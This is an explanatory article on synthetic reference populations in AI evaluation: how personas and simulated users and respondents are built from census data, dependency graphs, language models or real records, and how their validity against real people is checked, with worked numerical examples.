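# Synthetic reference populations in AI evaluation and their validity

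## What is a synthetic reference population?

A synthetic reference population is a set of fabricated people whose behaviour or answers evaluators use as the standard against which they test or compare an AI system. They may be survey respondents, job applicants, exam candidates, or customers played by a language model. Evaluators use them instead of recruiting real people, and usually draw conclusions about real people from the results.

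*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a simple example. It tests AI customer service agents on shop orders and flight bookings, with a language model, GPT-4, playing the customer. In one task, GPT-4 plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent under test talks to her, looks up the order and changes the shop's database. It passes if the database ends in the one state that the researchers marked as correct and its messages include how much she would save either way. GPT-4o, as the agent, passed about 61% of the retail tasks.

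That 61% is a success rate with customers played by GPT-4, but Yao and colleagues offered the test as an accurate assessment of agents meant to handle millions of conversations with real people. Sierra, the company behind the test, calls it "the standard for evaluating agent success" on its *𝜏-Bench leaderboard* page and points to its use in model releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen. The score alone can't show whether agents would do as well with a shop's actual customers as with simulated ones like Mei Davis.

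### Four roles

Mei Davis is a persona, which is a profile of one fabricated person, in prose or in a table, for a language model to act out. The model that plays her is a simulated user, because it takes the part of the person who talks to the AI system under test. This setup is now routine. *T1-Bench* (2026), for instance, pairs a simulated customer with an agent that searches, books and cancels across several kinds of service, with no human involved while it runs. A safety auditor might have one model play a lonely teenager who drifts towards talk of self-harm over forty messages, while the model under audit replies. The shop's test is meant to show that real customers would get their refunds about as often as the simulated ones, while the audit may be meant to show only that a real teenager could receive the same bad reply.

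A simulated respondent answers survey or experiment questions as a given persona. Many such answers form a reference distribution, which an evaluator can compare with an AI system's answers. For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 personas by sampling records from US census microdata and adding personality traits and quirks. They compiled 317,200 pairs of answers to contentious questions and marked which answer in each pair a particular persona would prefer, so that developers could test whether a chatbot suits a varied public or only the average person. Using the pairs this way assumes that real Americans with those profiles would prefer the same answers.

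The evidence for it is rather thin. GPT-4 wrote both answers in each pair, and the dataset is built on the assumption that a persona prefers the version GPT-4 rewrote to suit it. When GPT-4 judged the pairs in character, it agreed 96% of the time, but this largely measures its agreement with itself. Castricato and colleagues also had 80 people imitate 20 of the personas. This compares a model playing a persona with people playing the same persona, and leaves out anyone who actually fits the profile.

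In a matched-profile audit, the fabricated people can be static documents, such as CVs. A bias auditor writes two CVs with the same schooling and experience, puts a typically male name on one and a typically female name on the other, and submits both to a CV-screening model. If the scores differ over many such pairs, the auditor concludes that the model would treat real male and female applicants differently. This conclusion assumes that the name conveys sex to the model as a real application would, and that the rest of the CV resembles one a person might send.

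A test developer prompts language models to answer like pupils of different ability, records what share of them gets each question right, and treats that share as the question's difficulty. An AI system that solves the hard questions then looks impressive by human standards, provided that real pupils would struggle with the same ones. Other studies use a similar method. To get a range of easy and hard customer-service tasks, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times per task and sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the pair succeeded.

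### Why evaluators use fabricated people

Researchers usually use synthetic populations to save money and time. Even *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of how researchers test AI agents, acknowledges that real human interaction at evaluation scale is expensive and slow. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform with 8.3 billion persona records, compares weeks of recruitment and scheduling with hours of parallel runs. In market research, *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes how sellers of simulated respondents promise survey answers within minutes, at a fraction of the cost of fieldwork.

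Repeatability is a better argument for simulation than cost, because a larger budget would not make tests with real people repeatable. Someone who has returned a water bottle once knows the procedure the second time, so an evaluator cannot give two agents the same customer in the same state of mind. Balog and Zhai (2023), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, say that simulation may be the only way to run reproducible experiments on interactive systems. Yao and colleagues repeated simulated conversations to estimate how often an agent would pass the same task eight times out of eight. For GPT-4o in the retail tasks, the figure was about 25%, compared with 61% for a single attempt. Preference judgments are also hard to repeat, because a developer with a new model cannot easily go back to the people who judged earlier answers and ask them about the new ones. Simulated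 respondents are always available, although Balog and Zhai warn that their behaviour may shift when a vendor replaces the underlying model.

Simulated people can be used in tests that would be wrong or impossible to run on real ones. Engineers can try out a search tool for medical records without seeing any patient's file, or test an unfinished product without exposing customers to it. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) gives the example of a city emergency office that cannot stage a flood, so it tests the wording of an evacuation alert on simulated residents. A real resident may ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. The simulated residents respond to no wording if their persona includes "distrusts authorities" and to every wording if it doesn't, so a decision based on the test could endanger real residents.

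Suchecki and Florès list access to populations that are hard or expensive to reach as a selling point. This claim deserves more suspicion, because when surveyors seldom reach a group, there is little human data to check the simulation against. Seshadri and colleagues compared success rates with customers simulated by GPT-4o and with real Americans. The rates differed on average by 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the group that evaluators are more likely to lack.

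### Where the practice comes from

Synthetic populations predate language models. Transport planners needed them in the 1990s because traffic models simulate the trips of individual households, while the census describes each neighbourhood mostly in summary tables. In *Creating synthetic baseline populations*, Beckman, Baggerly and McKay (1996) combined such tables from the 1990 US census with a sample of individual records and generated households to fit them. *Generation of Synthetic Populations in Social Simulations* (Chapuis, Taillandier and Drogoul, 2022) describes a synthetic population as a simplified copy of a real one. Its makers design it to match chosen totals, such as the age pyramid, but it is never identical to the original.

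Software designers developed their own version of the idea, the persona, which is a named, semi-fictional user for the team to keep in mind. In 1983 the developer Alan Cooper began working from informal interviews with seven or eight users, and his 1999 book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* popularised personas as a design tool. Personas had to be useful in meetings, and few people asked whether they were representative. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) see the same omission carried over into research with language models.

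Engineers of spoken dialogue systems built simulated callers from rules and probabilities, often to train the systems. Balog and Zhai see a simulated user even in the standard tests for search engines, which score a ranked list as if a reader read down it in order and recognised every relevant document.

Medicine and social science have their own versions of synthetic reference populations. Medical schools train actors, called standardised patients, to present the same complaint to every student so that examiners can compare the students fairly. Discrimination researchers send employers fabricated job applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, and count the interview invitations they receive.

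In most of these traditions, somebody had to decide how the fabricated person behaves, in a formula or in an actor's training. With a language model, the evaluator writes a few lines about Mei Davis and the model supplies the rest, such as how she phrases a request, when she loses patience, and whether she notices a mistake. Simulated users therefore take little work to create, but reading the persona doesn't reveal most of the test's assumptions about customers, because those come from the model.

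### Target populations and human ceilings

The target population is the real people the evaluator wants to make a claim about. For a shop's refund agent, it might be everyone who contacts the shop in a year rather than all adults in the country. Researchers often leave the target population vague. Batzner and colleagues reviewed 63 persona studies published between 2023 and 2025 and found that 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative.

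Matching a target population is difficult because attributes come in combinations. Suppose half of a shop's customers are over 60, and half have never used a chatbot. Each figure describes a marginal distribution, which is how one attribute is spread over the population. The joint distribution is how the two attributes occur together. A quarter of the customers would be both over 60 and new to chatbots if the attributes were unrelated, but half would be if they coincided perfectly. A synthetic population can therefore match both marginal distributions and still contain only half as many inexperienced older customers as the shop has, and those may be the customers the agent fails.

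Beckman and colleagues used census records to check the joint distribution of household size and number of vehicles in their synthetic households, and found no substantial difference from the true distribution. Chapuis and colleagues point out that available tables often cover only a few attributes at a time, so the builder has to estimate the other combinations. Builders have even less data on the traits that matter in a conversation, since no census tabulates a trait like patience by age.

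The fair upper limit for a simulation is the human ceiling, which is how well one group of real people matches another, or how well a person matches their own earlier answers. A perfect match would be too strict a standard, because even real people do not match one another perfectly. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three separate groups of people work through the same 165 customer-service tasks, and measured resemblance on an index from 0 to 100. The human groups scored 92.7 against one another. The best of 31 language models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. It therefore falls about 17 points short of the human ceiling, which is a fairer measure than its 24-point distance from a perfect score.

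How accurately an agent can simulate a person is limited by how consistently that person answers. Harry and Feng cite a study in which agents built from interviews with 1,052 people matched those people's survey answers 83% as often as the people matched their own answers when they took the survey again. If people repeated 80 out of 100 answers (an invented figure), the agents would match about 66.

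### Realism and tester reliability

Realism is how closely simulated behaviour resembles recorded human behaviour. Tester reliability is whether an evaluation with simulated users scores or ranks AI systems as one with real users would. Realism doesn't prove tester reliability, though people tend to treat it as proof. A stilted simulated customer could still rank ten agents correctly if the stiltedness affects all ten equally, and a lifelike one could misrank them by being too forgiving of a particular kind of mistake. Balog and Zhai treat the ability to predict performance with real users as the ultimate measure of a simulator, and add that the correct ranking is often enough for comparing systems.

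Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, measured the two properties separately. They ran six simulators on 351 real sessions in which users and agents had worked together on projects such as web apps and games. The simulator that came closest to the reference ranking of the agents was not the one that most resembled real users. In another experiment, they told a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, to excuse one agent's errors. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of four existing sets of measures for judging simulators detected the favouritism.

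### Finding faults and estimating rates

How much realism an evaluator needs depends on the purpose of the evaluation. To find a fault, the evaluator needs only one conversation in which the agent does something it should not, and some reason to think that a real person could have behaved as the simulated one did. Li and colleagues rely on this when they argue that an imperfect but diverse simulated population can expose corner cases before deployment, and their argument holds for finding faults.

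If users are grouped by behaviour, an agent's overall failure rate is the sum of P(b) × f(b) over all the behaviours, where P(b) is the share of real users who show behaviour b and f(b) is the agent's failure rate with them. A simulation replaces P(b) with the shares in its own population. It may also get f(b) wrong, for example if its curt customers are easier for agents to handle than real ones.

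Changing only the shares of patient and curt customers changes an agent's overall failure rate. In an invented example, agent A fails with 10% of patient customers and 60% of curt ones, while agent B fails with 14% of patient customers and 20% of curt ones.

| Population | Share of curt customers | Agent A fails | Agent B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly polite simulation | 1% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
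| Real customers | 5% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Stress test | 50% | 35.0% | 17.0% |

With enough conversations, any of these populations will reveal Agent A's trouble with curt customers, and the stress test will reveal it fastest. But the stress test also makes Agent A's failure rate look nearly three times as high as it is, and it ranks the better agent below the worse one. The polite simulation ranks the agents correctly and slightly underestimates the failure rate.

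Real comparisons show larger errors, in both directions. Seshadri and colleagues took tasks that GPT-4o had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer, and found that it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with US participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded in 39.0% of attempts with people. Part of the gap on the failed tasks must come from how they were picked. A model can fail a task five times and pass it on the next attempt, so GPT-4o would probably have succeeded sometimes even with the same simulated customer. Still, adding or subtracting a fixed number of points cannot correct a simulation that is too harsh on some tasks and too lenient on others.

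Finding no faults in a simulated test is weaker evidence than finding one. If the simulated customers never lose patience, the test will miss any fault that appears only with impatient people, no matter how many conversations the evaluator runs. A fault can also be spurious, for instance when the simulated customer misstates her own order and the agent is blamed. The evaluator can often catch this by reading the transcript, but she can't learn from it how many real customers would have behaved the same way.

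## How is a synthetic population built?

A builder usually starts with a record of each synthetic person's attributes, such as age, region and job, and then gives it to a language model to role-play that person. The oldest way to get the records is to adjust a sample of real people until it matches census totals. Builders can also draw each attribute from a network of conditional probabilities, ask a language model to write profiles, or extract profiles from surveys, interviews and chat logs. Most large collections mix several of these methods.

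### Fitting records to census totals

Census totals rarely show how attributes combine. A survey does, but its sample may have the wrong proportions. Iterative proportional fitting uses both, rescaling the rows and columns of the survey's table (the seed) in turn until they add up to the published totals. Beckman and colleagues used this method for their synthetic households.

Suppose a shop surveys 100 customers about their age and whether they have ever used a chatbot. All the figures here are invented.

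| Surveyed customers | New to chatbots | Has used one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 60 or under | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The shop knows from other sources that, of every 100 customers, 60 are over age 60 and 50 are new to chatbots. The rows should therefore add up to 60 and 40, and the columns to 50 and 50.

The first step corrects the rows. The over-60 row adds up to 50 instead of 60, so this step multiplies both its cells by 60/50, which gives 48 and 12. It multiplies the other row by 40/50, which gives 16 and 24. The columns now add up to 64 and 36 instead of 50 each, so the second step multiplies them by 50/64 and 50/36. The top row becomes 37.5 and 16.7, and the bottom row 12.5 and 33.3. The columns are now right, but the top row adds up to only 54.2. Another round brings it to 59.0, and after a few more the table settles at 40 and 20 in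 the top row and 10 and 30 in the bottom row.

The rescaling preserves the strength of the link between age and experience. In the survey, the odds of being new to chatbots are 40 to 10 among the over-60s and 20 to 30 among the rest, so they are six times as high for the older group. In the final table, the odds are 40 to 20 and 10 to 30, still six times as high for the older group. Multiplying a whole row or column by one number cannot change that ratio.

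A builder without a survey might assume that age and experience are unrelated and start with 25 people in every cell. The same procedure then gives a different population.

| Customers | Fitted from the survey | Fitted from unrelated attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60, new to chatbots | 40 | 30 |
| Over 60, has used one | 20 | 30 |
| 60 or under, new to chatbots | 10 | 20 |
| 60 or under, has used one | 30 | 20 |

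Both populations match every total, but if an agent fails half of the older newcomers and 10% of everyone else, its failure rate is 26% in the first population and 22% in the second.

To turn the table into people, the builder draws survey respondents at random, with weights that reproduce the fitted cells, and copies their other answers as well. Combinations missing from the survey stay missing, because fitting multiplies each cell and a cell that starts at zero stays at zero. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a social simulation platform that uses this kind of fitting on existing persona collections. When a study needs a combination that no collection contains, the researcher can add synthetic respondents, which the platform labels as such, or leave the combination out and have the platform report the gap.

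### Sampling linked attributes from a dependency graph

A table works for a handful of attributes, but MatrAIx, the platform that Li and colleagues presented in August 2026, describes people by 1,290, ranging from age and region to attachment anxiety and an interest in Italian food. Even if each attribute had only two possible values, the number of cells in the table would have 389 digits, and no survey could fill them.

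Li and colleagues draw these attributes one at a time from a dependency graph, in which an arrow from one attribute to another means that the second depends on the first. The program draws each attribute after the ones it depends on. For example, it draws a person's education given their age bracket, and their English proficiency given their primary language and region. The probability of a complete record is the product of P(attribute | the attributes it depends on) over all the attributes.

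The graph has 6,999 arrows and 1,308 nodes. The 18 extra nodes are hidden factors, such as financial security, which make a family of attributes vary together but do not appear in the finished record.

To draw an attribute, the program scores each possible value. It starts with the value's share of the whole population, adjusts it for what the record already contains, and sets the score to zero if a rule forbids the combination. Li and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers for the English proficiency of someone in North America whose primary language is English.

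| Proficiency | Whole population | Primary language English | North America | Allowed? | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% | 10% | No | 0% |
| Basic | 30% | 8% | 20% | Yes | 2.8% |
| Fluent | 25% | 30% | 35% | Yes | 22.4% |
| Native | 15% | 60% | 35% | Yes | 74.7% |

"Native" is four times as common among people whose primary language is English as in the whole population (60/15), and 2.33 times as common in North America (35/15). Its score is therefore 0.15 × 4 × 2.33 = 1.40. "Fluent" scores 0.42 and "Basic" scores 0.053. The last column shows each score divided by the sum of the scores. Only the rule can set a score to zero, so unusual people remain possible, such as someone whose primary language is English but whose English is basic.

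This multiplication treats language and region as separate evidence, but they overlap, since most people in North America speak English. If region made no difference among people with the same primary language, the right figure for "Native" would be about 61%, not 75%. Li and colleagues can weaken any factor with an exponent, but choosing the exponent well requires data on language, region and proficiency together, which the method is meant to avoid needing.

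They add an arrow where a source reports one attribute broken down by another. A language model suggests pairs they may have missed, and a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. If an arrow is missing, the two attributes will be related only through any influences they share, even if they are closely linked in real life.

The starting corpus had about 10 billion records, and 21 rules against contradictions removed only 239,310 of them. The researchers then treated synthetic people who matched on 14 selected attributes as duplicates and kept one of each, which removed another 253 million. Real populations contain many people who match on 14 attributes, so this step made the most common kinds of people rarer. A final cutoff discarded another 1.3 billion records to reach the researchers' chosen size of 8.3 billion, which is close to the number of people alive.

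### Letting a language model write the profile

A list of attributes says little about a person, so many builders ask a language model to write a fuller description. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, did this on the largest scale with PersonaHub, a collection of a billion personas derived from web text. CAMEL-AI's software documentation page *Camel.prompts.persona hub* describes two prompts for the method. One asks a model who is likely to read, write, like or dislike a given text, and the other asks it to derive related people from an existing persona. Because the personas come from web text, their mix depends on what people publish online.

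Ge and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab built *Persona Hub* (2024) to add variety to training data such as maths problems, and the proportions of different personas hardly matter for that purpose. The public release contains 200,000 of the personas and comes with a warning about possible inaccuracies and biases. Researchers have since used the personas to stand in for people. *Polypersona* (2025), for example, adapted several thousand as simulated survey respondents. Zhang and colleagues exclude Persona Hub from any sampling meant to match a population, because its personas are plain text, with no separate fields for age or income.

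NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas starts from official statistics. *Designing Nemotron-Personas* (Meyer and Corneil) describes about 53 million personas covering seven countries. The software first draws five personality scores from a bell curve, then draws linked demographic attributes, such as age, education, occupation and place, from a graph similar in principle to MatrAIx's. A language model uses these to write the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. Finally, a model writes nine short descriptions of the person, for example as a traveller, a cook or a patient.

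NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) presents the six million American personas as validated against census distributions, but this covers only the demographic part. A language model makes up each persona's specific health conditions and typical behaviour with doctors from the rest of the profile. Someone testing a medical chatbot on these personas would have a realistic spread of ages and jobs, but the spread of illnesses would come from the model. Meyer and Corneil also report that NVIDIA uses the personas to simulate users when it trains its own Nemotron models, so a test of those models with the same personas would partly repeat their training.

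Smaller projects often have no demographic framework. Salminen, Amin and Jansen, in *Using AI for User Representation*, analysed 83 persona-writing prompts from 27 research articles and found that most ask for a single persona. Such a prompt does not control the mix of people, so a model can write much the same likely person every time.

To test what models add when given little information, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to invent the person behind each one, including gender, race, religion and politics. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no questions about personality, so the models had to supply the demographics themselves. About 99% of the people GPT-4o invented were white, and 0.1% were conservative. Women made up 26% of GPT-4o's people and 91% of GPT-3.5's, though both models received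 the same questionnaires.

These figures can't be checked against a correct answer, because GPT-4o had also filled in the questionnaires, playing people modelled on a young, mostly female sample. Even so, both models received identical input, so the gap of 65 percentage points between them must come from the models. Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give everyone the highest score for psychoticism, a personality scale that covers coldness, impulsiveness and disregard for convention. The share of non-binary people in GPT-4o's population rose from 29% to 89%, while in GPT-3.5's it stayed below 1%. If an evaluator used GPT-4o this way to create hostile users for a chatbot test, about nine in ten of them would be non-binary, and the evaluator could not tell whether the chatbot was reacting to their hostility or their gender.

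Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured how such additions change a simulated result. (This is a different paper from the one on MatrAIx.) They sampled 1,000 people per US state from census data on how age, sex and race occur together, with no language model involved. They then had models add progressively more to these records:

- income, education and occupation, chosen from fixed census categories
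- open-ended attributes such as political affiliation and leisure preferences
- a free-form description of the person.

Finally, they had models vote as each persona. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted, the plain census records produced the result closest to the actual 2024 presidential election. The simulated electorate moved further left as the model wrote more of the profile, and with free-form descriptions every state voted Democratic. The same leftward shift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had probably seen those results in training.

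The free-form profiles give some idea of why. They are full of words like "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mention hardship. When a model fills in a persona's political affiliation, it also largely determines that persona's vote before the election question is asked. The personas also drifted outside politics, for instance towards greener but more expensive cars and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li, Chen and colleagues had no human answers to those questions, so they could show that the personas' tastes shifted, but not that they moved away from the public's.

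Most of the models leaned left, but Yi-34B Chat leaned strongly right, so no single correction would work for all of them. The models in both *The Personality Trap* and this study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may lean less or in other directions, so a builder would have to measure each model's lean.

Other researchers argue for more detail. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) also starts from census-based records and has a model enrich them. According to its subtitle, a more detailed and realistic profile "is all you need". *DeepPersona* (2025) builds long profiles from a list of human attributes mined from thousands of real ChatGPT conversations. On a personality test, its simulated citizens deviated 17% less from real data than simpler ones did.

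This is consistent with the election result, because the 17% improvement is in personality scores, not votes, and is measured against other citizens simulated by a language model. More detail could well make individual personas more convincing while making the population as a whole less like the country. The election result is more relevant to an evaluator who wants to estimate a rate, because it compares richer profiles with plain census records on an outcome for the whole population.

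### Starting from real people

Builders can avoid some of this invention by starting from real people. Some interview people at length and build an agent from each transcript. *Synthia* (2025) removes handles, email addresses and other identifiers from people's posts on the social network Bluesky, then has a language model write personas from the posts. It also keeps the data on who interacts with whom.

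MatrAIx combines several such sources with its dependency graph. Its public release contains just under a million records.

| Source of the record | Number |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | 323,438 |
| Stack Overflow's survey of software developers | 113,120 |
| Amazon reviewers | 97,915 |
| General Social Survey (US) | 63,532 |
| PRISM, a study of people's preferences about AI | 1,487 |
| Volunteers | 355 |
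| Sampled from the dependency graph | 400,000 |

Nearly a third of these people are notable enough to have a Wikipedia biography. Records from real people also have many gaps. For the General Social Survey, Li and colleagues use only 18 survey variables and leave all other attributes blank. This is more honest than guessing, but the acting model then has to make up the missing details. For biographies and reviews, a language model picks the attributes that the text supports. Six people rated 100 of the extracted profiles at 4.1 out of 5 on average, with the lowest score (3.8) for avoiding unsupported claims.

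The volunteers' records look much more complete, and 272 of the 355 have an answer to all 1,290 questions. But when a volunteer marks a whole category as unfamiliar, the questionnaire fills it with neutral default answers, so some of these answers may not be the volunteers' own opinions.

To compensate for the unusual mix of sources, Li and colleagues choose the 400,000 synthetic people so that the whole release roughly matches published statistics on age, region, gender, and urban or rural residence. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 500,000 of the human records state a gender and only 150,000 of those are women. For women to make up half of the combined 900,000, 300,000 of the synthetic people must be women. The gender totals are then right, but two-thirds of the women are synthetic, while more than three-quarters of the men come from real people's data. Any difference between the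 two kinds of record would then look like a difference between men and women.

Zhang and colleagues, whose platform includes MatrAIx as one of five collections, caution that MatrAIx is calibrated only on single attributes and does not represent any real population. They attribute this caution to its builders, and Li and colleagues do describe the release as a best-effort match to four marginal distributions. The graph builds in links between attributes, but the final matching step doesn't check whether those links survive in the mixed release. Zhang and colleagues use only 18 of the 1,290 attributes and do not treat descriptions generated from attributes as evidence of real behaviour.

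Chat logs are one of the few sources that show how common each kind of user behaviour is. Liu, Khaziev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Personas*, point out that every conversation in a synthetic set can fit its persona even if the set as a whole has too few brief, task-focused users, for example. Their method, GroupPersona, labels each conversation in a reference set on 12 kinds of behaviour, such as politeness and persistence. It drops labels that follow from others (people who give commands, for example, also tend to write short messages). It then sorts the conversations into groups and simulates each group as often as it occurs in the reference set.

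This reduced the average mismatch in behaviour across four sets of conversations to 0.177, from 0.234 for the best competing method, where 0 means identical distributions. It made no difference on one of the two Reddit-based sets. The competing methods had no information about how common each behaviour was, which probably explains much of the gain. The reference conversations came from existing research datasets and Reddit threads, so GroupPersona has not yet been shown to reproduce the customers of a working AI assistant.

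### From record to acting persona

Software turns each record into instructions for a language model, which then acts as that persona. Li, Chen and colleagues used a single prompt containing the profile, a question and the possible answers, and asked the model to choose as that person would. MatrAIx adds a task, connects the model to a survey, chatbot, website or app, and records what the model does. The profile normally stays fixed throughout, although real people behave differently from one situation to the next.

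Li and colleagues tested whether the acting model follows its instructions. They chose ten visible habits, such as using emoji, telling stories or commenting code. They tested each habit in each of the four settings with five personas that had the habit and five that had its opposite, for 400 trials in total. Claude Opus 4.8 played the personas and also judged the transcripts. It judged that the behaviour matched the instructions in 366 trials, or 91.5%. When GPT-5.6-sol played the same personas and Opus 4.8 judged again, the figure was 79.2%.

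Opus 4.8 was never impolite in the five app trials that called for it, and GPT-5.6-sol failed in all 20 trials that called for a long-winded person.

The 91.5% measures adherence, meaning that a trait written into the instructions usually shows up in the model's behavior. The test was fairly easy, since the researchers chose habits that are visible in a short transcript. No human checked the verdicts. Without adherence the records would have no effect, but a model could follow every instruction and still behave unlike any real customer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that their personas withhold information, push back or give up the way people do.

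Their other results suggest that much of a record may have little effect on the models' answers. When personas reported their own age band, GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 matched the record about 16% and 17% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing, while Claude Haiku 4.5 matched it every time. Across 88 survey and task questions, the typical agreement between two models playing the same person was about zero after correcting for chance. Where two models did often agree, it was mostly because each gave nearly the same answer for everyone.

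The choice of the model that plays the personas can change a result more than the choice of population. In one task, personas looked at the pricing page of Notion, a note-taking app, and picked a plan. Of the same set of personas, 23% chose a paid plan when Opus 4.8 played them and 94% when Haiku 4.5 did.

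## How is it checked that a synthetic population represents a real one?

Evaluators have to compare the personas' answers with those of real people, as well as check the personas' records, because the same personas can give very different answers when a different model plays them. The checks range from asking whether the simulated people seem plausible, which is the weakest, to predicting the results of a survey before it takes place, which is the strongest. A population can pass several of the checks in between and still fail the next stronger one.

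### Choosing a task and a target population

A synthetic population can only be representative of particular people for a particular task. Personas that match a shop's customers on age may not match them on patience, which probably matters more for testing a refund agent. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, argue that a simulation needs to be accurate enough for its intended purpose, and that broad realism is neither achievable nor desirable.

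A simulation that is accurate enough for one task may not be for another. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, had GPT-4.1 play 1,271 people from the Baltimore area and answer 22 new survey questions. The average simulated answers ranked the questions in roughly the same order as real people's averages, which could help a researcher choose which ones to include. But the spread of answers differed detectably from real people's on 20 of the 22. For example, 85% of the simulated residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones, so a city planner could not rely on the simulation to estimate how much people walk.

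The human sample may not match the target population either. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had filled in a questionnaire about their work. The employees were 76% women and mostly under 40, and they answered around the start of the first COVID-19 lockdown. A model that matched them perfectly would not necessarily match the Lithuanian workforce.

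### Plausibility and "Turing tests"

Simulated people have face validity if they seem believable to someone who reads what they say. In a human "Turing test", judges read real and simulated conversations and try to tell them apart. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies of simulated societies and found that 15 relied only on subjective checks like these. In some studies the judge was another language model, which makes the check partly circular.

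Reading transcripts catches gross errors, such as a customer who forgets her own order. But untrained people are bad at recognising machine-written text, so a simulation may pass because the judges missed its flaws. A judge who reads one conversation at a time also can't assess whether the customers are realistic as a group. Each of a shop's thousand simulated customers may seem human, even if the population is unrealistic because all of them are patient.

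A much stricter test is to train a statistical classifier to separate simulated questionnaires from real ones, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did. Its score is the probability that it rates a random simulated questionnaire as more likely to be simulated than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median score across the 37 models was 0.99. This shows that the simulated people differ from real ones, but not that the difference matters for a given task. For instance, the models used a narrower part of the answer scale than people did, which may be enough for the classifier to tell them apart.

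### Official statistics

The simplest numerical check compares single attributes, such as the share of women or of people over 60, with a census. This would reveal a skewed collection like GPT-4o's, in which 99% of the people were white, but not wrong combinations of attributes, such as female former conscripts in South Korea, which conscripts only men.

*Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) audited the Korean edition of NVIDIA's persona collection for unrealistic combinations of attributes. It names conscription and the division of jobs between men and women as patterns that any faithful synthetic Korean population should reproduce. The collection matched Korea's basic demographics, but the audit concluded that matching single attributes does not guarantee realistic combinations.

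The result also depends on which official statistics the evaluator picks. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) compared the same Korean collection with the country's resident register and its census, which count people differently, and with figures for different dates. The real population changes after a dataset's release, so a measured distance from it means little unless the evaluator names the source and date of the statistics.

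### Comparing answers

Suppose that people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5, and that simulation A produces the right average but ratings that vary too little from person to person.

| Share choosing each answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Simulation A | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 3 | 0.2 |
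| Simulation B | 15% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 15% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Random answers | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3 | 2.0 |

All four means are 3, so a check on the average would pass even the random answers.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Among the humans, 20% are two steps from the mean and 40% are one step from it, so the variance is 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2. In simulation A, only 20% are one step away and nobody is further out, so the variance is 0.2 and the strongest views are missing. This is an example of variance collapse, in which simulated people differ from one another less than real people do. Simulation B has the right mean and variance, but its distribution of answers is still wrong because nobody chooses 2 or 4.

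To detect this, evaluators compare the whole distributions. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and human shares for each answer. For simulation A, the differences are 10, 10, 40, 10 and 10 percentage points, which add up to 80, so the distance is 0.40. This means 40% of the simulated people would have to change their answer to reproduce the human distribution.

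Total variation distance counts a change in an answer from 3 to 4 the same as a change from 3 to 1. Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, also accounts for how far answers have to move to make the two distributions match, measured as the average number of steps per person. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

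| Distance from the humans | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation A | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Simulation B | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Random answers | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The two simulations tie on total variation distance. A is worse on Wasserstein distance because its missing answers are at the far ends of the scale. B is worse on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which heavily penalises answers that real people give and simulated people never do. Anyone who reports only one of these measures is deciding, perhaps unintentionally, which kind of error matters.

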